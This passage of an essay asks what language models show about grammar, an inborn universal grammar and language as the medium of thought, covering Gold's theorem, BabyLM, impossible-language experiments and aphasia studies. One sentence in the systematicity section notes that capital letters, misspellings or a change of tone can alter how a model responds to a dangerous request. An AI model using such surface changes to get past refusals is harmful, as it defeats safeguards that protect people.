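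The same probe, trained only on English, also worked to some extent in other languages. These are the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B. Each score is the chance that a random acceptable sentence ranks above a random unacceptable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Language | Model's probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
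| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The probe appears to detect whether a sentence is grammatical rather than whether it is plausible. On pairs of grammatical sentences in which only one is plausible, it was worse at identifying the plausible one than the model's probabilities were, as a detector of grammar should be. Its scores were also only weakly or moderately correlated with those probabilities.

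This is good evidence that the models' activity contains something close to grammaticality that isn't just probability. But the scores of about 0.7 outside English fall well short of a native speaker's judgement. Wang and colleagues also did not alter the activity, so their study doesn't show whether the models use this information when they write.

### Systematicity again

Griffiths and colleagues take up Fodor and Pylyshyn's question and report that a new network design isn't enough by itself. Networks trained on perfectly systematic examples often fail to generalize systematically. *Meta-learning* helps much more, because it trains a network on many small tasks, each with its own rules, so the network has to learn how to work out new rules from a few examples.

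Brenden Lake, one of the five, had tried this with made-up languages. In one of them, "dax" means a red dot, "wif" means a green dot, and "fep" means that the previous item appears three times. Someone who has seen "dax fep" should be able to work out that "wif fep" means three green dots. The meanings change from one training task to the next, so memorizing them does not help. A network trained this way combined words about as systematically as people do, and it made some of the same characteristic mistakes, which a purely symbolic program would not make.

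Large language models show much of this flexibility too. About 67 per cent of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training text shared. But Griffiths and colleagues also note that capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone can alter how a model responds to a dangerous request, which is closer to the piecemeal behaviour Fodor and Pylyshyn described.

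Defenders of the 1988 argument might reply that the training still explains why the networks are systematic. Griffiths and colleagues partly agree, because the networks learned from data produced by symbolic systems such as natural languages and programming languages. But they propose that symbols describe the problem a mind has to solve, while networks describe how it approximates a solution. On that view, people can be systematic without having symbols in their heads. This considerably weakens the 1988 argument, which depended on there being no other good explanation.

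### Two readings

A follower of Chomsky can take these findings as confirmation. Linguists identified subjects, clauses and phrases from speakers' judgements. Decades later, engineers trained networks to predict text without giving them any grammar and found many of the same distinctions inside them. It would be odd for a text predictor to develop anything like phrase structure if it were only a convenient notation for linguists.

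Rumelhart and McClelland's successors can draw the opposite lesson, that nobody needs to build the rules in. Suzuki and Sugawara compare language models to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighbourhoods divide into groups even though residents have only mild preferences about their neighbours. Schelling's model refutes the claim that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it doesn't show why any real city is segregated. They argue that a language model can likewise count against a claim that something is impossible without built-in constraints, even if the model works nothing like a person. Lupyan writes more bluntly that if a model uses language well and doesn't fit Chomsky's recent theory, "so much the worse for minimalist syntax".

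The two readings are compatible, because the first is about language and the second is about what a learner has to start with. (Whether children could start with as little is a separate question, since they encounter far less language than the networks do.) The first reading gives the evidence claim some support, but less than it seems to. It shows that what people say and write has this structure, which Harris also believed without drawing any conclusion about minds. People must do something to produce the structure, but a network that recovers it from their text doesn't show what they do.

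The second reading is well supported as a claim about what has to be built in, but it would go too far to add that the trained network contains no rules. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland could compare their network to a honeycomb because nothing in the network corresponded to "add -ed". In the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied, one unit stores the fact that the subject is plural until the verb needs it, and the network makes more agreement errors when that unit is switched off. The unit's role is much closer to that of a rule than anything in a honeycomb is.

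## Do language models refute the idea of an inborn grammar?

Children learn to speak from far fewer words than language models need. Chomsky holds that people are born with a *universal grammar*, a set of constraints that apply only to language and that no other species has. His best-known argument about learning, the poverty of the stimulus, is that children hear too little evidence to learn their grammar without such constraints.

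The standard example is about questions. English speakers turn "the man is happy" into "is the man happy?" by putting "is" first. A child who has heard many such pairs could settle on either of two rules:

- Move the first "is" to the front.
- Move the "is" of the main clause to the front.

The rules give different results only if the subject contains another "is", as in "the man who is tall is happy". The word-order rule turns this into "is the man who tall is happy?" and the clause rule turns it into "is the man who is tall happy?" In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted 30 children, aged three to five, to ask questions of this kind. The children made many mistakes, but never the one the word-order rule would produce.

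According to Chomsky, children hardly ever hear the sentences that would decide between the two rules, so they must be born with a preference for rules about structure. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued in 2002 that such sentences are not so rare. In 2011, Amy Perfors and colleagues disputed that the preference must be inborn. They compared several kinds of grammar as explanations of recorded speech to children, and one with nested phrases did best. A learner who has adopted phrases to explain everything else already has a reason to prefer the clause rule, even without hearing the deciding questions.

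Whether language models refute the idea of an inborn grammar depends on how strong a version of the idea is meant. The *in-principle version* is that a learner without inborn knowledge of grammar could not learn a language from any amount of text. The *scarcity version* is that such a learner could not learn one from the amount of language a child hears. The *limits version* is that the inborn grammar also determines which languages people can learn, so there are conceivable languages they could not learn. All three go further than the claim that language structure is evidence of how minds work, since speakers could have a mental grammar that they learned entirely from experience.

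### What Gold proved

A theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967 seemed to support the in-principle version. Gold imagined a learner who receives the sentences of an unknown language one at a time, in any order and with any number of repetitions, as long as each sentence eventually appears. Nobody tells the learner which strings are not sentences. The learner guesses a grammar after every sentence, and succeeds by eventually reaching a correct one and never changing it.

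Gold proved that no learner can succeed with every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. The languages of finite-state grammars form such a class, as do those of phrase-structure grammars.

Languages built from a single word, "a", show why. The first language contains only the sentence a, the second contains a and aa, the third contains a, aa and aaa, and so on. One further language contains every string of a's. If a learner can learn all the finite languages, an opponent can repeat a until the learner guesses the first language, then repeat aa until the learner guesses the second, then repeat aaa, and so on forever. Every string of a's eventually appears, so this is a fair presentation of the infinite language, but the learner never settles on a guess. A learner who guesses the infinite language early can also fail, because if the true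 language is finite, no later sentence will expose the mistake.

The theorem shows that a learner in this position needs some restriction on the grammars it considers, but not that the restriction has anything to do with nouns or clauses. Gold's conditions are also harsh, because the learner must succeed even when an opponent presents the sentences in the worst possible order, whereas parents aren't trying to mislead their children. To explain how children learn language despite this result, Gold suggested that the class of human languages may be narrower than it looks, that children may get corrections nobody has recognized as such, or that the sentences they hear may come in a partly regular order.

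### Evidence from what never occurs

Another way around the problem is to use probability. Ray Solomonoff, who had taken part in the Dartmouth workshop, published the most general version in 1964. His ideal learner considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives an n-bit program the weight 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict what comes next, it adds up the weights of the programs that produce each possible continuation. Solomonoff later proved that if the data come from any process a computer could simulate, the learner's total expected error stays finite however long the data continue. No real machine can carry out the method in full, because no general procedure can determine which programs will ever produce the data.

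James Horning applied the idea to grammar in his 1969 Stanford thesis. He assumed that the speaker's grammar gives each rule a probability and that the learner hears sentences drawn at random from that grammar. Under these assumptions, a learner who starts with a preference for simpler grammars will, with probability 1, settle on a correct phrase-structure grammar from sentences alone.

The randomness matters because it makes the absence of a sentence type evidence that the grammar forbids it. Suppose a strict grammar allows four questions, all equally likely, and a loose one allows those four plus four like "is the man who tall is happy?", with all eight equally likely. If the child hears 20 questions, all from the first four, the probability of that particular sequence is (1/4)^20 under the strict grammar and (1/8)^20 under the loose one. The evidence then favors the strict grammar by a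 factor of 2^20, or about a million, although nobody has corrected the child.

Horning and Solomonoff both built in a preference for short descriptions, but that is not knowledge of grammar. By 1969, then, there was good mathematical reason to doubt that learning a language requires an inborn grammar even in principle. However, Horning's method tries possible grammars one after another, which would take far too long for English, and neither result gives any reason to think that a child's few million words would be enough.

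### Piantadosi's case

In 2023, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi posted a sweeping attack on universal grammar, *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi, 2024). He recalls that his undergraduate syntax textbook offered a "proof" that parts of syntax must be innate because nobody can learn an infinite, productive system. He argues that large language models have none of the constraints that linguists called necessary, yet capture almost all the important phenomena.

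Piantadosi gave ChatGPT the sentence "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" and asked for a single question. It produced "Is the accordion that is being repaired out in the rain?" He adds that the puzzle of which "is" to move arises only if one assumes that speakers make questions out of statements, and that a program trained to predict text may not make them that way.

Piantadosi also maintains that training a network is a way of comparing theories. He imagines a physicist who is unsure whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance, and who writes down a formula that covers both:

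F = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

If measurements push α towards 0, the physicist has chosen the second theory by fitting a number. In his view, a network's billions of adjustable numbers cover a vast range of theories of language in the same way, and training finds one that works.

This also lets him answer Miller and Chomsky's objection that childhood is too short for learning so many numbers. The values in a network depend on one another, and a single sentence with the subject before the verb can shift millions of them at once.

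One answer about an accordion is weak evidence, since ChatGPT's training text contained a great many questions and probably some linguists' discussions of this type of question. But the general point does not depend on that answer, because programs given no grammar now write grammatical English at any length. This is very hard to reconcile with the in-principle version of the argument.

### Too much text

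Most of Chomsky's defenders retreated to the scarcity version of the argument. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) object that people become fluent after hearing several orders of magnitude less language than the models process, and they consider how children learn from so little to be the central mystery.

The linguist Roni Katzir added that ChatGPT had failed to learn some things even from all that text. English speakers accept "the man that Ann met and that Bill will ask about", but not "the man that Ann met and that Bill will ask about the weather", because a gap in one of the joined clauses requires a gap in the other. Given a longer pair of this kind, ChatGPT preferred the bad sentence. Katzir said that a bigger model's success would change nothing, because people and models should be compared on what they learn from the same amount of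 language. That standard is fair, but it also means that ChatGPT's failure is not very informative.

Piantadosi replied that language models probably need most of their text to learn about meaning and the world, which children can learn about by looking and touching. Learning syntax alone might take much less text. In 2023 neither side had good evidence on this.

### Which part of a model is inborn?

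Other critics denied that a language model is a theory of people. Jon Rawski and Lucie Baumont accused Piantadosi of a logical error, because a program that behaves like a speaker may work quite differently inside, just as a wet person may have been in the shower rather than swimming. Piantadosi accepted that his argument isn't a deduction but answered that very little in science is. He's right about science, but this only makes the models one candidate explanation of how people learn, to compare with others.

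The dispute continued in the *Italian Journal of Linguistics* in 2025, when several linguists responded to Cristiano Chesi's *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (2024). Chesi, who works in Chomsky's tradition, wanted his colleagues to make their theories precise enough to test on shared data. Ramchand (2025) pointed out that this complaint is milder than Piantadosi's, which challenges the foundations of Chomsky's approach. Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, thought that the crisis in generative linguistics reflected the limited social ambitions of Chomsky's followers and had little to do with rigour.

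Chesi's closing article, *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling* (2025), relies on a distinction that is standard in his field, between an adult's grammar and the inborn equipment that let the adult acquire it. A trained model corresponds to the adult, and the network's design and training method correspond to the newborn. Evidence that a trained network represents subjects and clauses therefore does not bear directly on universal grammar. The relevant question is how much knowledge of grammar the designers built in before training.

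Kodner and colleagues suggested that whatever biases designers build into future networks will be a form of universal grammar. Piantadosi rejected this, and he seems to be right, because every learner is biased toward some patterns over others. If any such bias counts as universal grammar, the thesis of an inborn grammar is true of every learning machine and is no longer a claim about people or language in particular.

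### A middle position

Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, centre their account on *inductive bias*, which is everything apart from the data that leads a learner to favour one hypothesis over another. Any set of data fits many hypotheses, just as a straight line and a wavy one can pass through the same points, so a learner needs some bias to choose between them. Futrell and Mahowald compare asking how much a learner can get from data alone to asking how close a runner can get to the finish without saying where the runner started.

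They therefore accept Chomsky's premise that something must come before the data, but doubt that it has to be a set of strict rules that excludes most conceivable grammars. Large networks have soft biases, which make some patterns easier to learn without excluding the others. Many of these biases, such as a preference for patterns among nearby words, would also help with tasks other than language. On this view, language models are compatible with inborn biases in people, even some that are specific to language, but they undermine the claim that such biases must be narrow and absolute.

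The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* invited commentaries, and Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answered them in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a dialogue with 25 guests. The two report that some linguists saw their moderation as a disguise. Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz wrote that the pair's "centrism is an illusion". They also doubted that the line between soft and hard constraints makes sense, because every learner is limited to hypotheses that a computer could represent. Futrell and Mahowald replied that this limit is real but trivial. Even specialists in machine learning were surprised by how little a network's outer limits explain about what it learns, compared with its biases within those limits.

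Tom McCoy raised the possibility, more favourable to Chomsky, that the networks succeed because training leads them to the structures linguists proposed. Futrell and Mahowald agreed that this would be a striking victory for Chomsky's school, but thought that no one had yet demonstrated it.

### Training on a child's share of words

Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has provided a rough test of the scarcity version. Competitors train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the early teens. Large models are usually trained on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026).

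A standard grammar test in the competition, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject. A model is correct when it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The winner of the 2024 round, GPT-BERT, was correct on about 86 per cent of the pairs after training on 100 million words and about 81 per cent after 10 million. Individual people agree with the intended answers about 89 per cent of the time. Most of the grammar in this test can evidently be learned from about as much language as a child encounters, as Piantadosi had predicted.

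Chesi's team entered the same round with a network whose internal arithmetic imitated Merge, the operation that, in Chomsky's recent theory, joins two elements into a phrase. The network barely reached the organizers' baseline. Chesi took some comfort from its consistency, because on most types of sentence it made the same choice, right or wrong, more than 80 per cent of the time. One small entry can't show that Merge is useless, but building it in did not give the network the advantage a believer in universal grammar might have hoped for.

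Even with a limit on words, a network's training differs from a child's experience. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the first round's text was of a kind that children plausibly encounter, and the rest included Wikipedia. Competitors could train their models on the same text many times, and in 2024 the entries that used more computation tended to score higher. The challenge was also limited to English at first. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), Gul, Cotterell and colleagues announced a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest for Chinese.

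High scores are also hard to interpret. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little text, the result depends mostly on the model's inductive bias, which comes from its design, training procedure and starting values. A high score may mean that engineers have found, by trial and error, a set of biases that suits English. Such a score counts against the idea that only a universal grammar could make up for scarce evidence, but it confirms that learners need something to make up for it.

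BLiMP scores also average over many kinds of sentence, and Chomsky's example is harder. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on transcripts of speech to children and tested them on questions like the one about the tall man. The results for both kinds of network fit the word-order rule better than the rule based on sentence structure.

The training task seems to strongly affect which rule a network learns. McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained to turn statements into questions learned the word-order rule. Futrell and Mahowald report that in 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same sentences with a more realistic training task, and that their networks learned the clause rule. The sentences came from a small artificial grammar, so this result doesn't overturn Yedetore's. The scarcity version is still reasonable for this one construction.

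### Languages that no one speaks

The argument about limits on what people can learn reached a wide audience in March 2023, through a *New York Times* essay by Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, who works on AI. They wrote that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". On this argument, if a network learns a language no human could learn, and does so as easily as it learns English, its success with English reveals nothing about people. Piantadosi found it ironic that linguists who had long argued that learning from data was impossible now complained that it worked too well.

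Kallini and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on the BabyLM text and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled the words and others reversed parts of sentences. One moved the verb's ending four words to the right, as in "he clean his very messy bookshelf s". No known language has a rule that counts words like this. They measured each model's *perplexity*. A perplexity of 10 means that a model predicts as badly as if it were choosing evenly among ten words each time. The models had higher perplexity on the altered languages than on English.

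Critics questioned whether the comparisons were fair. Tim Hunter noticed that the moved ending differs from the English one in two ways. Its position depends on counting, and it is separated from its verb. Such separation is common in human languages, so a fair control would also separate the ending from its verb, but position it by phrase rather than by counting, for example after the whole object.

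Random shuffling has a different defect, because it destroys information and so makes text harder to predict for any learner, whatever its biases. Reversing every sentence destroys no information, since the reversal can be undone, and a perfect predictor would do equally well in both directions. Reversible changes are therefore a much better test of what a network learns easily.

Results from other languages were less consistent. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Yang and colleagues from the same year. In that study, GPT-2 usually learned real languages better than altered ones, but it had lower perplexity on an impossible version of Italian than on real Italian. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) compared whole sets of languages and found no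 stable boundary between real and impossible ones. How easily GPT-2 learned an impossible language depended largely on the real language it was based on.

Leivada and colleagues then ran a different experiment, first released in September 2025. They measured the probability that each of eight trained models assigned to different endings of the same sentence. After "John was craving a glass of", the ordinary ending was "cold water". The others were "water cold" (ungrammatical), "cold tears" (odd) and "cold laptops" (nonsensical). The experiment used 50 sentences of each type.

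All eight models gave ungrammatical endings such as "water cold" a lower probability than ordinary ones. Nonsensical endings were even less probable, by an average of 2.3 to 4.7 bits of surprisal. Seven models gave odd endings such as "cold tears" about the same probability as ungrammatical ones, and the eighth gave them a lower probability. Leivada and colleagues conclude that a model's probabilities alone cannot reveal whether it distinguishes bad grammar from other kinds of strangeness.

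In February 2026 came a result that seemed to point the other way. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained GPT-2 on English, on English with every sentence reversed, and on English with a rule that put "not" at the beginning of sentences with an even number of words and at the end of the others. Here is the final loss, the average surprisal per piece of text in natural logarithms, so lower is better:

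| Training text | English | "Not" placed by word count | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simple sentences | 0.83 | 1.63 | 1.81 |
| BabyLM, about 100 million words | 2.81 | 2.73 | 3.54 |

Reversed English was harder on both sets of text. The counting rule was much harder on the small set but made almost no difference on the large one. LSTMs showed little difference between the three languages on either set. Wang and Ma trained each model only once, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

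The September and February findings conflict mainly because "impossible" means something different in each. Wang and Ma tested how easily a network learns a whole language with a strange rule, which bears on the limits version. Leivada and colleagues tested how a network that already handles English responds to an English sentence containing a mistake. Their result is a reason for caution about using probability to measure grammar, but a network could fail their test and still have difficulty learning reversed English.

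The results of the training experiments also conflict, because their setups differ. GPT-2 has some bias towards English word order, but the strength of that bias varies with the rule being altered, the amount of text, the type of network and the real language used for comparison. The bias is enough to refute the essay's claim in its absolute form, but it falls well short of a boundary between human and inhuman languages.

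Researchers disagree about what a network must do to be informative about human language learning. Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that learning even some impossible languages disqualifies a network as a model of human learning. Bolhuis and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Large language models are not about natural language* that we can learn nothing from such networks about how children learn. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, would instead use the failures to redesign the networks step by step until they better separate possible from impossible languages.

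All of them depend on what people can learn, and there is little evidence about that. In 1993 Neil Smith and colleagues taught invented languages to a man with an extraordinary gift for learning languages. He seems to have mastered two supposedly impossible rules but failed at one that required counting words. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real rules from Italian and Japanese, along with false ones, such as putting the negative after the third element of the sentence. The German speakers learned the false rules as accurately as the real ones.

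Brain scans did differ, with more activity in the left frontal language area for the real rules, and Bolhuis and colleagues treat this as proof that the brain distinguishes real rules from invented ones. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that the volunteers may simply have had no practice with the invented kind. The volunteers were also adults who already spoke a language, whereas the limits version is about what a child could acquire as a first language. It would be unethical to test that by raising a child on reversed English.

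## Is language the medium of thought?

Even if every speaker has a mental grammar, inborn or learned, people might use it only to talk and listen. The claim that language is the medium of thought is about what happens in their minds the rest of the time. Its best-known modern defender was the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose book *The Language of Thought* (1975) revived an idea from the late Middle Ages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits William of Ockham with the first systematic treatment of the idea, around 1323.

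### Fodor's inner code

Psychologists in the 1970s explained choosing, perceiving and learning as kinds of computation. Fodor argued that computation needs symbols to work on, so anyone who accepts these theories should also accept that the mind has an inner code.

The symbols must have separable parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares the phrase "a red dog" with a picture of one. A writer can delete "red" and still have "a dog", but the part of the picture that shows the dog's colour also shows its shape. If thoughts are more like phrases than pictures, a thinker can rearrange their parts, as Fodor's later argument about John and Mary requires.

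Fodor denied that the code is English or any other spoken language. On his account, a child learns the word "dog" by forming a guess, such as "this word applies to dogs", and testing it. To form that guess, the child must already have an inner symbol for dogs. If that symbol came from a second learned language, the child would have needed a third language to learn the second, and so on. At least one code must therefore be unlearned. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the code could take many physical forms, much as a sentence can be written on paper or stored in a row of electrical switches.

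McCarthy had speculated in 1955 that people manipulate words, and that they generalize by admitting new ones. In Fodor's theory, by contrast, a new word can only label something the thinker could already express in the inner code, so learning never adds to what a person can think. Fodor accepted the consequence that a huge number of concepts are inborn, which many philosophers found incredible. He also argued from the assumption that learning a word means formulating a hypothesis about it. Elman's network learned classes of words without formulating any hypotheses, so that assumption now needs a separate defence.

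The idea of a mental code has other support. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, cite research from many areas in which people and some animals seem to use abstract symbols that combine. A commentary, *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, calls their case "rather weak". Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, accepts part of their case but finds no good evidence that creatures without language have mental symbols for "not" or "or". If she is right, people may get some of their logical symbols from the language they speak, whereas Fodor proposed that the mental symbols come first.

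### Chomsky's instrument of thought

Chomsky's position lies between McCarthy's and Fodor's. He holds that people think with the same system that underlies their English or Japanese, but without the sounds and word order. In *Minimal Computation and the Architecture of Language* (2016), he concluded that language is "primarily an instrument of thought, not of communication".

One of Chomsky's arguments is about questions such as "which book will John read?" In his theory, an operation called Merge first builds "John will read which book" and then joins "which book" to the front, so the structure contains the phrase twice. Both copies are useful for interpretation, because the question means "for which book is it true that John will read that book?" But speakers pronounce only the first copy, so listeners have to work out where the second one belongs. Chomsky took this as a sign that language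 is well designed for thought but awkward for listeners.

Chomsky drew the same conclusion from "instinctively, birds that fly swim". "Fly" is closer to "instinctively" than "swim" is, but the sentence can only mean that the birds swim instinctively. Meaning therefore depends on structure, not on word order, which he thinks speakers add only because they can't say two words at once. In a text on chomsky.info (2020), he described communication as "still more peripheral to language design" than speech itself.

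The argument from questions is weaker than it looks. It depends on a theory in which the silent copy exists. Even if the copy exists, leaving out a phrase the listener can recover saves the speaker effort, as Chomsky acknowledged, so an efficient system of communication might well leave it out too.

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) disputed Chomsky's long-standing argument that a system designed for communication would not be so ambiguous. They replied that thoughts don't seem ambiguous. Someone who says "they are flying planes" knows whether "they" refers to planes or pilots. But ambiguity is useful for communication, because speakers can reuse short words and rely on context to make the meaning clear.

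They also measured how far apart related words are. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", each pair of directly linked words gets a distance of 1 if they are neighbours, 2 if one word separates them, and so on. The distances add up to 13 in English order and 15 in an order like that of Japanese. Two orders that mix these patterns, and are rare among the world's languages, give 20 and 22. In real sentences from 37 languages, related words are closer together than they would be in random orders.

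Short distances make sentences easier to say and to understand. But they would also help someone with limited memory think silently in sentences, so they don't settle whether language is the medium of thought. Evidence from people who have lost their language is more direct.

### Reasoning after language is lost

A stroke or other brain damage can cause aphasia, a loss of the ability to use or understand language. If people need language to think, severe aphasia should make thinking impossible. Fedorenko and colleagues list many patients who lost both words and grammar but could still do arithmetic, reason about causes, follow what another person believes and find their way around. According to The New York Times (2024), such patients can work out that 456 becomes 654 after being shown that 123 becomes 321.

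The most detailed study of logic, Kean, Fung and colleagues' *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (2026), tested two people, S.A. and G.S., whose brain damage covered much of the area used for language. Both did little or no better than chance on tests of grammar. For instance, they had great difficulty telling who splashed whom in "the diver splashed the dolphin".

In one task, S.A. and G.S. saw a list of numbers turn into another list, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule by testing guesses on new lists. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither did worse than people without brain damage. G.S. drew diagrams to explain the rules. In the other task, they had to complete patterns of shapes. S.A. solved 25 of 30 and G.S. solved 26, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

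The researchers also scanned the brains of healthy adults. They first located each person's language areas by comparing the response to sentences with the response to lists of made-up words. Then they measured whether harder reasoning made the same areas more active. One test used arguments like these:

- Easier: If the block is large, it isn't yellow. The block is large. Therefore it isn't yellow.
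- Harder: If the block is large, it isn't yellow. The block is yellow. Therefore it isn't large.

These are the differences in the language areas, as a percentage change in the scanner's signal:

| Comparison | Extra response |
|---|---|
| Sentences rather than made-up words | 1.55 |
| Finding a rule rather than applying a known one | 0.26 |
| Harder rather than easier patterns of shapes | 0.15 |
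| Harder rather than easier arguments | −0.04 |

Only the first two differences were statistically reliable. The language areas responded about as strongly to the arguments about blocks as to ordinary sentences, since people had to read the arguments, but harder logic did not increase that response. It increased activity in other frontal and parietal areas instead. Earlier scans had shown the same separation for arithmetic, algebra and reading computer code.

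Fedorenko and colleagues also note that people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, often have an intellectual disability but nearly typical language. A working grammar therefore doesn't guarantee good reasoning.

The evidence from the patients is more persuasive than the scans, because a scan can miss brief or weak activity, whereas S.A. and G.S. solved the problems without a working grammar. But there were only two patients, and the researchers couldn't give them the arguments about blocks, which are made of sentences. The patterns of shapes require guessing as well as deduction. Both patients had also learned to reason before they lost their language, so language might be needed to develop the ability but not to use it.

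The best evidence on whether language is the medium of thought comes from deaf children whose parents don't sign. Some of these children go for years with almost no language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that they can still learn mathematics and reason about causes and relations, though some of these abilities develop late.

### What the critics answer

Watumull, who co-wrote the *New York Times* essay with Chomsky and Roberts, complained in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* (2024) that Fedorenko and colleagues never define "language" or "thought". He also doubted that anyone can infer the purpose of language from which parts of the brain are active. The first complaint is fair, but his own definitions are worse for the debate. He holds that logic is simply syntax, the arrangement of symbols by rules. On that definition, S.A. and G.S. were using language when they found the number rules,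 and no patient's abilities could ever be evidence against the claim that language is the medium of thought.

A better reply for a follower of Chomsky would be that aphasia destroys the link between inner language and speech but leaves inner language intact. Fedorenko and colleagues tried to rule this out. The brain areas they study respond to speech, writing and signing, and are active both when people produce sentences and when they understand them. This pattern fits the abstract system Chomsky describes better than it fits machinery for hearing or pronouncing words. Anyone who still believes the inner grammar is undamaged has to explain why it did not help people with aphasia in the diver and dolphin example, even in writing.

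Other neuroscientists, Drijvers, Small and Skipper, argue in a letter to which Fedorenko replied in 2025 that language is "widely distributed across the brain" and that averaging the scans hides this. If so, some of the areas active during the logic tasks might also contribute to language. This objection weakens the evidence from the scans but has little effect on the evidence from the patients, whose loss of grammar showed in their behavior.

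Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue that separate brain areas for language and thought don't rule out an effect of language on thinking. They cite studies in which people with aphasia did worse at nonverbal reasoning, or had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Healthy people learn categories more easily if the categories have names, and find rules harder to learn while doing a second task that uses language. Deaf adults who grew up without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers every day.

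Kean and colleagues had answers to some of this. Strokes often damage neighbouring brain areas, so patients can lose language and reasoning together even if neither depends on the other. Many of the tasks meant to occupy people's language, such as repeating syllables, mainly occupy the brain areas for speech sounds. Neither answer explains the findings about number words, which are the best evidence for Lupyan's view.

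The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Lupyan and colleagues write that the effects they describe "do not imply that the medium of thinking or perceiving is linguistic". They think language supplies ready-made abstractions, such as "seven", that a person could hardly invent alone. Kean and colleagues accept that words can help people learn ideas and keep track of intermediate results, as digits and diagrams can.

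Fodor's theory is compatible with all of this evidence, because it never required his inner code to be in the language areas. Kean and colleagues consider one of its descendants, the *probabilistic language of thought*, among the most promising explanations of their results. In this theory, concepts are parts of small mental programs that can also represent how likely something is. But their scans do not support it over the alternatives, in which people reason with something like mental pictures or with templates of familiar situations. The evidence from patients therefore counts heavily against the version of the medium claim in which adults think in English, but hardly at all against the version in which they think in Mentalese.

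### Formal and functional competence

Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, including Fedorenko, applied the brain's separation of language and thought to machines in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). They call knowledge of a language's rules and patterns *formal competence*. *Functional competence* is what a person needs to do things with language, such as reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. Completing "the keys to the cabinet" with "are" takes formal competence, while working out from a story where someone left the keys takes functional competence.

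"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" (2024) judged that the models of the time had nearly mastered formal competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, but were unreliable at functional competence, the ability to use language in the world. Since people use different brain systems for the two, the paper suggested that a model trained to predict words would need special training or additional parts to acquire functional competence.

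Their judgement of formal competence has held up, but their description of functional competence is out of date, at least for reasoning. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Special training played a large part in these results, as Mahowald and colleagues had expected.

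Models' other functional skills are more uneven. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one example, Mary says that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50 euros, and Paul hasn't mowed it. Logic leaves open whether he got the money, because Mary did not say what happens if he doesn't mow, but people usually conclude that he didn't get it. In another, Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven," and John isn't hungry. Logic leaves open whether there is pizza, but people assume that there is.

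Some models followed the logic exactly but missed what a speaker would normally mean. Others gave every conditional the same reading. Neither reasoning models nor the larger commercial ones consistently did better. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Morosi and colleagues present this as formal competence without functional competence, but their results don't fit the distinction very well. Mahowald and colleagues count logical reasoning as a functional skill, and many of the models got it right. The models lacked a different functional skill, recognizing what people usually mean.

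Lupyan and colleagues also object to what people conclude from the distinction. A language model probably uses different circuits for grammatical agreement than for diagnosing a patient. But they argue that it would be a mistake to call its medical ability independent of language, since the model acquired that ability from text.

### Reasoning in writing

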